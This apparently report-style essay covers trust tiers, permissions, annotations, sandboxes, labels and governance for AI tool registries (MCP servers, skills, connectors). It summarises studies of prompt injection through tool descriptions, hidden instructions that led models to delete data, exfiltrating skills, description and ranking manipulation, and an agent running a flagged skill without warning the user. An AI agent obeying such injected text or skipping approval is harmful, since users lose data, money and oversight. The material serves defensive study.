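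## Should a tool's tier limit what an AI system may do with it?

Reviews, scans and pinning all miss some harmful tools, so the damage also depends on what an AI system lets an installed tool do. Some designers want tiers only to inform users, while others want them to set permissions, so that a community tool can do less than a curated one.

### Informing users or restricting tools

Skilldex informs users but doesn't block installation, even for a skill that scores 12 out of 100 for format. Saha and Hemanth worry about workarounds and argue that quality signals lose their value once users see them as obstacles to installation.

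A better argument against letting tier alone set permissions is that a tier describes how closely someone checked a tool, while the access a tool needs depends on its job. A community backup tool has to read many files, and a verified weather tool doesn't need to read any. If permissions followed tier alone, the backup tool couldn't read the files it has to back up, and the weather tool would have access it never needed.

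The risk is that a scanner's warning never reaches the user. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a skill for checking and applying software updates. VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner had both flagged it, but the agent ran it without showing the user the findings or asking for confirmation. The skill then fetched files from unverified outside servers and tried to install unrelated software.

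Permission limits can protect people who never read tier labels, and the limits still apply after a model has obeyed a malicious instruction. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, lets built-in tools run freely but requires the user's approval for every call to a user-installed MCP server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) suggests medium trust for community servers and high trust for official or signed ones.

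Tier-based limits can fail if people treat a high tier as proof of safety. An email provider's own tool will still send a contract to an attacker if another tool's description misleads the model. Limits that are too tight also push users towards unlisted tools with no limits. A reasonable compromise is to use the tier to set a tool's maximum permissions, and to grant only those the task needs.

### The four-tier access model

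Jiang and colleagues propose four tiers that describe what an agent may do with a skill.

| Tier | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 1. Metadata only | See the skill's name and description |
| 2. Instruction access | Read the skill's instructions |
| 3. Supervised execution | Act, with the user's approval for each action or inside a restricted environment |
| 4. Autonomous execution | Act without approval for each action, within preset limits and under monitoring |

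Untrusted skills start in tier 1, and moving up requires an explicit decision backed by provenance. A skill that behaves reliably over several runs in tier 3 may move to tier 4, but one safety violation should move it back down.

An attacker can earn such a promotion by behaving well at first, as postmark-mcp did for 15 versions. *Skill-as-API* (2026), a design for agents that call each other's skills, therefore doesn't let successful use raise trust automatically. The calling agent drops a tier after three failures in a row, and can also drop one after completing a joint project. That would be tiresome for a calendar tool someone uses every day. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends tying trust to a hash of the skill's exact contents, so a changed version would have to earn its tier again, though the hash wouldn't detect changes on a remote server.

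Jiang and colleagues warn that tier 2 can turn into tier 3. Suppose an agent reads a meeting skill whose first instruction is to upload the user's calendar to a certain address. The agent already has calendar and web tools, so it may do so at its next step, although nobody has allowed the skill to act. Since nobody is supervising, as tier 3 requires, the result could even resemble tier 4.

To prevent this, the software that runs the agent has to block tool calls while the model reads the instructions, or send those calls through a separate approval step. Tier 1 has a similar weakness, since someone could write a skill's description to persuade the agent to load the full skill. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the software running the agent, not the skill's own metadata, must control every change of tier.

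Some current software lets a skill's publisher influence which tools an agent can use without confirmation. A skill's author can list tools in a field called `allowed-tools`. *Beyond Maliciousness* reports that at least one major agent stops asking for confirmation before using the listed tools but keeps every other tool available, so despite its name, the field grants permission without restricting the agent.

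### Annotations and approval prompts

MCP servers can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. If a server leaves a hint out, the protocol assumes the riskier answer.

| Hint | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes delete or overwrite something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
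| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

Claude uses the read-only and destructive hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. It could run Google's `suggest_time` without asking if the tool is marked read-only, but would always ask before running a tool marked destructive because it deletes events.

`create_event` is harder to classify. Anthropic wants the destructive hint on tools that "modify or delete data". Model Context Protocol (2026) advises developers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something. A developer could therefore mark `create_event` as non-destructive, even though it also emails invitations to everyone on the list.

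A tool's publisher sets the hints that describe its behavior, and a dishonest publisher can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. A reviewer's test provides a reason to trust the hint, but Claude's directory doesn't require that test for Community connectors. A false read-only hint could therefore let a Community tool make changes without prompting the user for approval.

Software can check whether a skill could use more access than it declares. Bhardwaj built a program that does this, and in Bhardwaj's own test it caught about 93% of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. Bhardwaj proves that a skill the program passes can't exceed its declaration, but the proof covers only the kinds of behaviour that the program models. A malicious skill could also pass by declaring broad access and staying within it.

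Many servers provide no hints to check. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random and got 195 to run. Those 195 servers had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In a hand-picked sample of well-known servers, the figure was 41.5%.

Applications often ignore the hints. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source applications and development kits. By default, 32 had no approval step for ordinary MCP calls, and a destructive hint changed nothing in 39. An estimated 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP Registry also had no confirmation step of their own.

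Some servers require the input `confirm=true` before they delete anything, but the model can supply this itself. Yao and colleagues tested five low-cost models by hiding, in a list of notes, an instruction to delete an extra note. One model never followed the instruction, and the other four deleted the extra note in 479 of 960 runs. On the server that required confirmation, the models often added `confirm=true` even when the hidden text didn't mention it.

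Yao and colleagues then paired 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing ensured that a person approved the call. If applications asked the user before calling any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But they would also interrupt users much more often. Among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share that triggered a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Tiers could reduce these interruptions if applications relied on the hints on curated tools and ignored those on community tools.

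### How well people catch dangerous requests

A permission prompt helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

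The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed far more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported. The evidence still suggests that people stop paying close attention when they are asked about everything, which is a reason to save prompts for the calls that matter most.

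Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose it may already have differed from the others. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It is unclear how this affects the rule that destructive connector tools always prompt.

### Sandboxes and separate credentials

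A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, network addresses and secrets a program can reach. Unlike an approval prompt, it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a sandbox for MCP servers, modeled on Android's app permissions. Each server comes with a list of the access it needs. The system installs the server in a container, looks up the network addresses on the list and blocks all other traffic.

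Bühler and colleagues tested a sandbox on a server they had written to steal a private key. Without the sandbox, the server stole the key. When the sandbox blocked network access, the server could read the key but couldn't send it. When the sandbox also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key.

In tests with malicious and vulnerable servers, the sandbox stopped all nine attacks that tried to reach files, commands or addresses without permission. It added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. It did not stop a time server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payment tool was allowed to make payments. A time-zone converter that redirected email would get through for the same reason.

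Someone has to write the list of permissions for each server. Bühler and colleagues generated lists automatically and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Only 21 developers gave a verdict, and 17 of them accepted the list as correct. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own settings.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends a sandbox for every server, with no access to the host computer's credentials. It also describes sandboxing by tier, with trusted servers in a local sandbox and untrusted ones in a remote sandbox. Neither sandbox helps if the server runs on its maker's own machines.

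Separate credentials can limit those servers too. If a community calendar server holds a credential that shows only free and busy times, it can't read meeting titles, whatever its code does. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system for investigating break-ins in which each tool runs under its own account with only the permissions it needs. If an attacker tricks the agent into making the wrong call, the call still can't do anything the tool's account doesn't allow.

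*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes even narrower passes. Each specifies a tool, the allowed inputs, the type of operation and an expiry time. An agent could receive a one-hour pass to look up one colleague's free times this week. If a malicious instruction then told the agent to look up the chief executive's calendar, the system would refuse the call.

### Rules about combining tools

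Limits on single tools miss attacks that combine several permitted steps. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads private data, compresses it so that filters don't recognise it, and sends it out with a general network tool. The user may have approved each tool separately without wanting this result.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* proposes a rule for each ordered pair of tools. The rule can allow an agent to call the second tool after the first, forbid the call, or allow it and record it for checking. For example, a company could forbid its agents from calling an outside web tool after reading the mailbox.

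Willison (2025) describes a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg. Tools that expose the agent to untrusted instructions are red, and tools that can take critical actions are blue. An agent should avoid having tools of both colours at once. The scheme needs only one label per tool instead of a rule for every pair, but it would forbid useful work, such as reading a client's email and sending a reply.

Rules about the order of calls would not stop the attack through the time-zone converter, because the agent never calls the converter. To prevent that attack, an application has to treat a community tool's description as untrusted text as soon as the user connects the tool, and tighten the limits on what the other tools may do.

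### Limits that depend on the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillScope* that a skill's permissions should depend on the user's request. They describe a skill that records periods of focused work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also tells the agent to send a report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. Sending the report could be appropriate if the user had asked for it.

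In one study, an action went too far if the request didn't authorise it or if the task still succeeded when rerun without it. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (about 10%) took at least one such action.

Wu and colleagues rewrote the skills so that each of those actions happens only when the task calls for it, because deleting the actions would break the skills for users who want them. This cut the number of excessive actions by 88.56%, and all the legitimate tasks they tested still worked. A registry could make these changes before publishing a skill, but they would not be enough for a malicious skill whose harmful behaviour never appeared during testing.

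### Controls inside organisations

A company can restrict staff to a private registry or a list of permitted servers. It can also manage skills like any other outside software. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* recommends keeping an inventory of skills, reviewing them before installation, monitoring them for changes and planning how to respond to attacks.

Anthropic also scans skills and plugins that members of its Enterprise customers upload or edit. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes three results:

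- **Pass:** the item installs normally.
- **Warn:** Claude couldn't fully verify the item, and users must acknowledge a caution before using it.
- **Fail:** the scan found malicious content, and the item is blocked.

An owner, or someone with permission to manage the organisation's libraries, can choose "Allow anyway" where Anthropic offers that option. This removes the warning for everyone who has access to the item, so a mistaken approval affects colleagues who never see that there was a problem. The decision covers one version, and the next version gets a new scan.

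The scan doesn't cover MCP servers, skills that arrive through them, skills that users create with Claude, or anything already in the organisation when scanning began. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use its settings for US health privacy law get no scans. Some of these organisations probably hold the most sensitive data. Anthropic also warns that a skill made without malicious intent could pass the scan and still cause harm.

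### Agents that install their own tools

An agent that can install tools can expand its own abilities during a task. A Skilldex feature reads a project's files and asks a language model which skills would help. A person approves or rejects each suggestion, then installs the approved skills by hand. But the `--yes` setting, intended for automated setups, approves every suggestion at once.

Skilldex also gives agents their own install tool, which has no approval step. The application therefore determines whether a person gets to approve an installation, and most of the applications Yao and colleagues examined don't require approval by default.

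Zhou describes an agent that is approved to write and test code, and then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. In most systems, the agent's old credentials keep working, although it can now do much more. Under Zhou's certificate scheme, they would stop working until someone approved the new tool. This is safe but slow, since even adding a harmless unit converter would hold up the work.

As a compromise based on tiers, an agent could install tools by itself from a list of exact versions that its company has approved, but ask a person before installing anything from the community tier. A new tool should not receive any credentials automatically. Even searching needs care, because the agent reads tool descriptions written by strangers. It would be safer for the agent to search before it has opened any private data. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) adds that a system that finds and combines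 skills automatically must also audit those steps automatically.

Skills that an agent writes for itself also belong in the lower tier until someone has tested them. Jiang and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of 86 tasks, such skills lowered agents' success rates by 1.3 percentage points, while curated skills raised them by 16.2 points.

### A policy for a community calendar tool

A company could combine these controls in a policy like the one below. "Ask" means a person sees the exact details before the call goes ahead.

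| Tier | Read public data | Read private data | Write | Spend or delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | Allow | Allow, with a narrow credential | Allow if easy to undo; ask if it affects other people | Ask every time |
| Community | Allow, with limited inputs | Ask once, then allow with a narrow credential | Ask every time | Block |
| Unlisted or flagged | Ask every time | Block | Block | Block |

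Under the policy, the AI system asks for approval more often when it uses community tools, and it interrupts people less by using curated tools for routine work without asking as often. The studies by Yao, Bühler and Wu measured controls that apply to all tools alike. Nobody seems to have tested whether varying these controls by tier works better.

A community calendar server might have four tools, one each for listing public holidays, finding free times, creating events and deleting events. The server runs on its maker's machines, so the company using it can't put it in a sandbox.

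The agent can call the public holidays tool without asking. The application accepts only a country and a year as inputs because, even though the tool only reads data, a free-text field could send private information to the tool's maker.

An employee approves free-time lookups once and gives the server a credential limited to free and busy times. The tool's maker can learn when people are busy but not whom they are meeting.

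Before each call to the tool that creates events, the application shows the title, time and attendees. This tool needs a stronger credential than the one for reading free times, and some calendar services may only offer one that can also delete events. In that case, blocking the delete tool stops the agent from calling it, but the server's own code could still delete events. A cautious company would leave the server with the free-times credential and have the agent create events through the calendar provider's curated tool.

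**Deleting events.** The policy blocks this tool. The agent can use the provider's tool instead, with a person confirming each deletion.

The table doesn't cover how the community server's descriptions might affect other tools. If the employee also connects a curated email tool, the application should show the recipient and ask before sending any message, while the community server is connected.

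## Do labels and rankings lead to safer choices?

A label, unlike a permission limit, protects users only if it changes which tool they or their AI systems choose. People and models respond to labels differently, and most of the evidence about people comes from websites and older software stores.

### How badges help and mislead people

A badge helps most when two tools look alike. If a bank's server and an imitation have similar names and descriptions, a badge on only the bank's server can show users which to pick.

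People seem to respond to badges. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, cites a study of price-comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. *GitHub Marketplace for Practitioners and Researchers to Date* (2022) looked at 374 apps that displayed install counts. Apps that GitHub verified averaged 21,831 installs, compared with 437 for the others. GitHub may have verified apps that were already popular, so this doesn't show that the badge attracted users.

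A badge misleads people who read "reviewed" as "safe". Edelman studied TRUSTe, a company that charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal. Edelman checked the behavior of about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up for sites' emails and installed their downloads. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The table also covers a stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine.

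| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common on untrustworthy sites, appearing on 0.38% of them compared with about 0.17% of trustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for sites' popularity and type, or compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

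Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an easily obtained seal attracts the sites that most need to look respectable. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own statements and had reportedly revoked only two seals in ten years. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, and its sites were slightly more trustworthy than average, but only three were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance. Its strictness also kept the programme small. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new ones.

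Edelman suggests that many people are slow to learn to ignore a worthless seal, so later members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. The figures fit this account. None of the 28 sites with TRUSTe's seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did at the time of the study.

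TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both accounts could be true, because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and didn't restrict harmful downloads or the amount of email a site sent. Visitors who saw the seal probably didn't know about these limits.

The top badges for Claude and ChatGPT avoid part of this problem because Anthropic and OpenAI choose which tools to consider. A malicious developer could still try to earn one by first making a popular tool. Badges that require only control of a web domain are easier to get. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024), a study of extensions for the code editor VS Code, found that 7% of those it had tagged for harmful content had a verified-domain badge. This is reassuring only if the badge is more common among extensions overall. If 30% of all extensions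 have it, those with the badge are much less likely to be harmful, but if only 7% do, they are as likely to be harmful as the rest.

None of these studies randomly showed a badge to some people and hid it from others. There seems to be no published experiment of that kind on an AI tool registry.

### What makes a model choose a tool

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing. When the descriptions were identical too, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in the list 80.2% of the time and the second 13.6% of the time.

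They then changed one description in each pair and tested both orders. The models had no way to check the added claims. A claim that the tool was actively maintained led GPT-4.1 to use it 79.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the tool with the original description. Mentioning a famous company or person increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9% to 44%, but had little effect on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The most effective single sentence of self-promotion made both models use a tool more than seven times as often as the other tool in the pair.

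*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests per group. The researchers rotated the order so that each tool came first equally often. A model with no preference would choose each tool 20% of the time, and the researchers measured what share of choices would have to change to reach that even split. For example, if one tool got 60% of the choices and the other four got 10% each, 40% of the choices would have to change. The models' averages ranged from 25% to 37%.

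The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the user's request. Scrambling descriptions changed choices more consistently than scrambling names. Familiarity also mattered. After Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on text about one tool, the model chose that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. Established tools may therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on a registry's labels.

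Saha and colleagues found similar weaknesses in how newer models choose skills. They copied 100 ClawHub skills and added one promotional sentence to each copy's description. Four models, including GPT-5, then chose between the original and the copy in 2,000 trials each. They picked the copy 77.6% of the time on average, although both versions worked identically. Exaggerating a skill's abilities and using forceful wording had the largest effects, but claiming that a skill was secure or well maintained was also effective. A publisher's unsupported claim to be trustworthy can therefore compete with a registry's real label.

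### Whether models use labels and provenance

Models respond strongly to some badges. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where AI agents chose among eight products with randomly assigned badges, positions, prices and ratings. The table shows how two badges would change the chance that an agent picks a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

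| Model | With an "Overall Pick" badge | With a "Sponsored" badge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 7.9% |

The agents followed the "Overall Pick" badge even though the researchers had assigned badges at random, without regard to quality. A registry's badge might steer agents just as strongly, which could help or harm depending on whether the badge was accurate.

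Models seem to make much less use of information about who made a claim. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested models on 72 choices between two software packages. The registry's own data, such as release dates, favoured one package, but the other package's publisher had added a false statement about it. The next table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the package whose publisher made the false statement.

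| What the model saw | Wrong choices out of 72 |
|---|---|
| The description as written | 72 |
| The description, presented as the publisher's words | 72 |
| The same, with a warning that nobody had verified it | 51 |
| A registry note beside the false statement, telling the model not to rely on it | 3 |
| The description without the false statement | 0 |

The model often repeated that the publisher had made the statement, then treated it as fact. The registry's note worked much better, but in the three remaining failures the model misread it as a warning about the honest package. When the dishonest package had a valid signature, models still made the wrong choice 69 times out of 72, and in half of the replies they cited the signature as a reason to believe the statement.

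Some models were much more susceptible than others. When they had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the dishonest package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72 cases.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a trust label in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. In 450 tasks for open models, they marked the same statement as coming from either a trusted or an untrusted source. When the statement conflicted with the correct action, switching the label changed the model's action in only 5.4% of cases. A statement marked as untrusted still reduced the model's preference for the correct action, by about half as much as one marked as trusted.

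AI systems also rarely look for evidence of trustworthiness themselves. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested coding assistants on six software projects. The assistants took a step to verify a package in 8 of 1,344 trials with trust signals available, and in none of the 384 trials without them. Seven of the eight cases came from one project, so the difference may be due to chance.

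It would be safer for the application to apply tiers before the model sees any tool descriptions. Blankenstein and colleagues propose a similar filter to make choices fairer. A small model lists the tools that can do the job, and the software picks one at random. In their test, 99.6% of the tools the small model listed were suitable, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones.

Random choice is fair to developers, but it gives a malicious copy the same chance of being chosen as the curated original. An application could choose among suitable curated tools first and turn to community tools only if it finds none. It could also remove publishers' claims about competitors, as Louck and colleagues recommend. Their check tests whether a claim concerns someone else's product, without having to decide whether the claim is true. It flagged only 0.9% of 645 ordinary pairs of listings.

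### How rankings compete with tiers

Anthropic ranks connectors in Claude's directory by how much people use them, so a popular Community connector can appear above a Verified one that few people have tried. A high position brings more users, which helps the connector keep that position. Popularity may also help it earn the Verified badge, since Anthropic reviews connectors that seem highly useful. A connector that arrives early could therefore continue to rank above a safer one that arrives later.

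Position affects AI agents' choices too. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Agents still favored the top position when they saw a plain text list and when the researchers told them to ignore position. An extra 0.1 stars in a product's rating also raised its chance of being chosen from 10% to between 15% and 20%, so even a few fake reviews could make agents more likely to choose a product.

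Search results can also be manipulated. Saha and colleagues added a short passage, about 1% of the average file's length, to each of their 100 skills. In a search system that compares meaning, the altered skill scored higher than the original 86% of the time. When ranked against 20 popular skills in its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time.

They then tested a score modelled on ClawHub's:

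score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The score doesn't account for how closely anyone has checked a skill. Assuming a natural logarithm, a new skill's first 100 downloads add about 0.37 to its score and the next 100 add 0.06. For a skill with 10,000 downloads, another 100 add less than 0.001. This keeps popular skills from becoming impossible to outrank, but it also lets a few fake downloads help a new skill a great deal.

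Altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases when they had an average download count. When they had no downloads, they won 94% of comparisons with newly published skills at launch and 40% an hour later. Saha and colleagues ran these tests on their own copy of the scoring system, so results on the live site could differ.

Popularity is only a rough guide to safety. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh showed no malicious behaviour, but that up to 9% of them had weaknesses an attacker could exploit, such as careless handling of credentials. Malicious skills can also reach a trending list, as the Paperclip clones did.

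Someone who sees a single connector suggested in a chat has nothing to compare it with, so a Community label can only make them hesitate. An operator could suggest Community connectors only when no Verified connector fits. In search results, it could rank each tier separately. Both changes would make it harder for new developers to find users, so the operator would need to review promising newcomers quickly.

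### What a good label would say

Users who see only a checkmark have to guess what was checked. A better label would include who checked the tool, what they checked, the version and the date. The table shows a possible label for a time-zone converter that runs on its maker's server.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Who published it? | The owner of example.com; business identity not checked |
| Who checked it? | The registry's staff |
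| What did they check? | They ran every tool and compared the results with the descriptions |
| What didn't they check? | The code on the server |
| Which version? | 1.4, with a hash of the tool descriptions |
| When? | 3 November 2026 |
| What can it receive? | Times and city names |
| What has changed since? | Descriptions unchanged; changes to the server's code unknown |

The registry should work out for itself what a tool can access. *Beyond Maliciousness* examined 6,309 skills and found that half showed signs of being able to run commands on the user's computer, while 13% showed signs of access to credentials. Only 770 declared which tools they used, and 59% of those declarations understated what the skill could do, so labels that repeated them would often be wrong.

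The listing could show one sentence, such as "Tools tested on 3 November 2026; server code not inspected", and link to the rest. If the descriptions changed, the registry could replace the sentence with "Changed since testing". This is more useful than a permanent checkmark because users can see when the evidence is out of date.

To enforce rules without relying on the model to interpret a badge, applications need the same facts in a fixed format that publishers can't edit. It is unclear whether Claude or ChatGPT receives a tool's label when choosing among connected tools.

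Nobody seems to have tested whether detailed labels lead to safer choices than checkmarks. A registry could randomly show users one or the other, place a tested tool beside a harmless look-alike, and record which tool they connect. It could run the same comparison with AI agents, varying the order of the tools to separate the effect of the label from the effect of their order.

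## Who makes the rules, and who answers for harm?

A registry's operator decides which tools to admit, what its labels mean and when to remove a tool. Operators range from large AI companies to small groups of maintainers. Most use their terms of service to shift responsibility for harm onto publishers and users, though European law limits how far they can do this.

### Four kinds of operator

| Operator | Example | Who sets the rules | What a rejected publisher can do |
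|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Claude's and ChatGPT's directories | The company | Use the company's appeal process |
| Working group | Official MCP Registry | Maintainers from several companies | Open an issue on GitHub |
| Open-source project | ClawHub | The project's maintainers | Fix the tool or appeal |
| Organisation with a private registry | An employer's approved list | The employer | Ask the employer |

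An AI company can pay reviewers and act quickly, but it makes its rules alone. Anthropic can change its directory terms without notice, and it doesn't negotiate them for standard listings. OpenAI gives developers 15 days' notice before most material changes take effect.

The MCP Registry belongs to the Model Context Protocol project, which is now part of the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation announced that foundation on 9 December 2025, with founding projects from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four active members in the registry's working group. The group's two leads came from PulseMCP, which runs a directory of MCP servers, and Stacklok, which makes software for managing them. The leads set priorities, the group agrees technical designs by consensus, and the protocol's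 core maintainers must approve any change to the specification. The charter makes the group responsible for moderation tools but contains no procedure for deciding removals or appeals.

On ClawHub, any signed-in user can report a skill, package or comment. OpenClaw can hide listings, ban publishers and cancel the tokens they use to publish. It can also act against people who abuse the reporting system, which should discourage developers from filing false reports about competitors.

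An employer with a private registry can reject any tool without giving a reason. It also suffers much of the harm if it approves a bad one, so it has a strong incentive to be careful. But it may have to build or buy the registry. The Model Context Protocol project doesn't list private servers. It recommends that companies host their own registries, but doesn't support those that want to run its registry software. Anthropic doesn't offer separate directories for individual organisations. Administrators can push skills to every user in their organisation (The Decoder, *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*), so one mistaken approval could affect the whole staff.

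### What the MCP Registry removes

The Model Context Protocol project calls its moderation policy "quite permissive" and tells people who use the registry's data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

| The registry removes | The registry keeps |
|---|---|
| Illegal content, including copyright violations and hacking tools | Servers with security vulnerabilities |
| Malware, whatever the publisher's intentions | Low-quality or buggy servers |
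| Spam, such as one server submitted under many names | Servers that do the same thing as others |
| Servers that don't work | Servers with adult content |

Some of these distinctions are hard to make. A server for authorised security testing could look like a hacking tool, a term the policy doesn't define. The registry's terms, which took effect in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), also ban malware shared in good faith or for research. A security company therefore couldn't run an experiment like AIR's there without breaking the rules, even if its code did no damage.

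The decision to keep servers with known vulnerabilities is the most debatable. Many flaws are minor, and removing a popular server over one could disrupt the people who rely on it. Keeping the entry also lets subregistries attach a warning, but nothing requires them to, so a user may never learn of the flaw. The registry already has a "deprecated" status, and a similar public notice for serious unfixed flaws would be a reasonable compromise.

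The project leaves most of the checking to package registries and subregistries. Anyone can flag a bad server by opening an issue in the project's GitHub repository, and the maintainers can then block the server. They may also erase its metadata in extreme cases, such as when the metadata itself is unlawful.

A publisher appeals in the same repository, giving the server's name and explaining why it doesn't meet the criteria for removal. Because the repository is public, other people can follow the case, which they can't do when a developer appeals to OpenAI by email. But the policy sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't require a different maintainer to make it.

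### When every layer relies on another

Suppose researchers publish a flaw in a remote calendar server that lets strangers read users' appointments. The MCP Registry keeps the server's entry because its policy allows vulnerable servers. No package registry scans the server, and a marketplace copies the entry without testing the server. An AI application then offers the server because the marketplace lists it. Under the application's terms, users should connect only tools they trust, but they can't inspect the server.

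Dividing the work this way can make sense. npm can inspect a package's code, and a marketplace is more likely to hear complaints from users. But nobody has to confirm that anyone else did their part. Checks also cost money for whoever runs them but benefit everyone, so each organisation has a reason to leave them to the others.

Subregistries could reduce this problem by publishing which checks they ran on each server, and applications could treat a missing result as a failed check. The final check seems best left to the application's developer, who can block any call because every call passes through the application.

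### Operators that compete with the tools they list

Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI products and also decide which outside tools can reach those products' users. OpenAI wants plugins to provide functions that its products don't already have. This keeps out pointless copies, but it could also exclude a better version of a built-in feature. A plugin could also break the rule later if OpenAI added the same function to ChatGPT.

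Anthropic excludes tools that use AI to generate images, video or audio, unless it gives written permission. It makes an exception for design tools that produce things like slides and diagrams. Its policy doesn't give a reason for the ban, so it is hard to tell whether the aim is safety, quality or something commercial.

Some rules affect how developers earn money. OpenAI lets plugins sell only physical goods. The developer of a paid calendar service can therefore serve existing subscribers through ChatGPT but can't sell new subscriptions there or link to a page that sells them. A shop selling paper calendars, by contrast, can send customers to its own checkout. Both companies also ban advertising in tools, which protects users but removes another source of income.

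The MCP Registry's leads could have conflicts of interest too, since their companies work in the same market. The charter reduces this risk by keeping the group from ranking servers or choosing between them for users.

Entry requirements burden small developers more relative to their size. Anthropic asks for documentation, support contacts, a test account with sample data and at least three working examples. OpenAI has similar requirements. Under its *App Developer Terms* (2025), developers may have to pay minor charges for verification, and OpenAI reserves the right to charge submission or publication fees later. An established software company probably has most of this material already, while a hobbyist would have to create it with no guarantee of a listing.

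### Whether strict entry protects users

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict unofficial connectors, which link an AI system to a service that the connector's developer doesn't run. OpenAI doesn't approve plugins whose main purpose is to provide such a link. Anthropic requires developers to own or control the services their software connects to, though a plugin may use any connector already in the directory. If a railway company hasn't built a connector for its timetable, an enthusiast generally can't list one.

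The case for this strictness is that it protects users. The postmark-mcp package was an unofficial connector to an email service, so either company's rule, if enforced, would have kept it out of that company's directory. An official connector also comes from a company that users already deal with and can hold responsible.

But people who need a tool that the registry excludes may install it anyway. Claude users can add any server by its address, and Anthropic warns them that they are connecting to an "unverified" service and should review its permissions themselves. The enthusiast's timetable connector would then reach users without even the automatic scan that Community connectors get. Nobody seems to have measured how often people install excluded tools this way.

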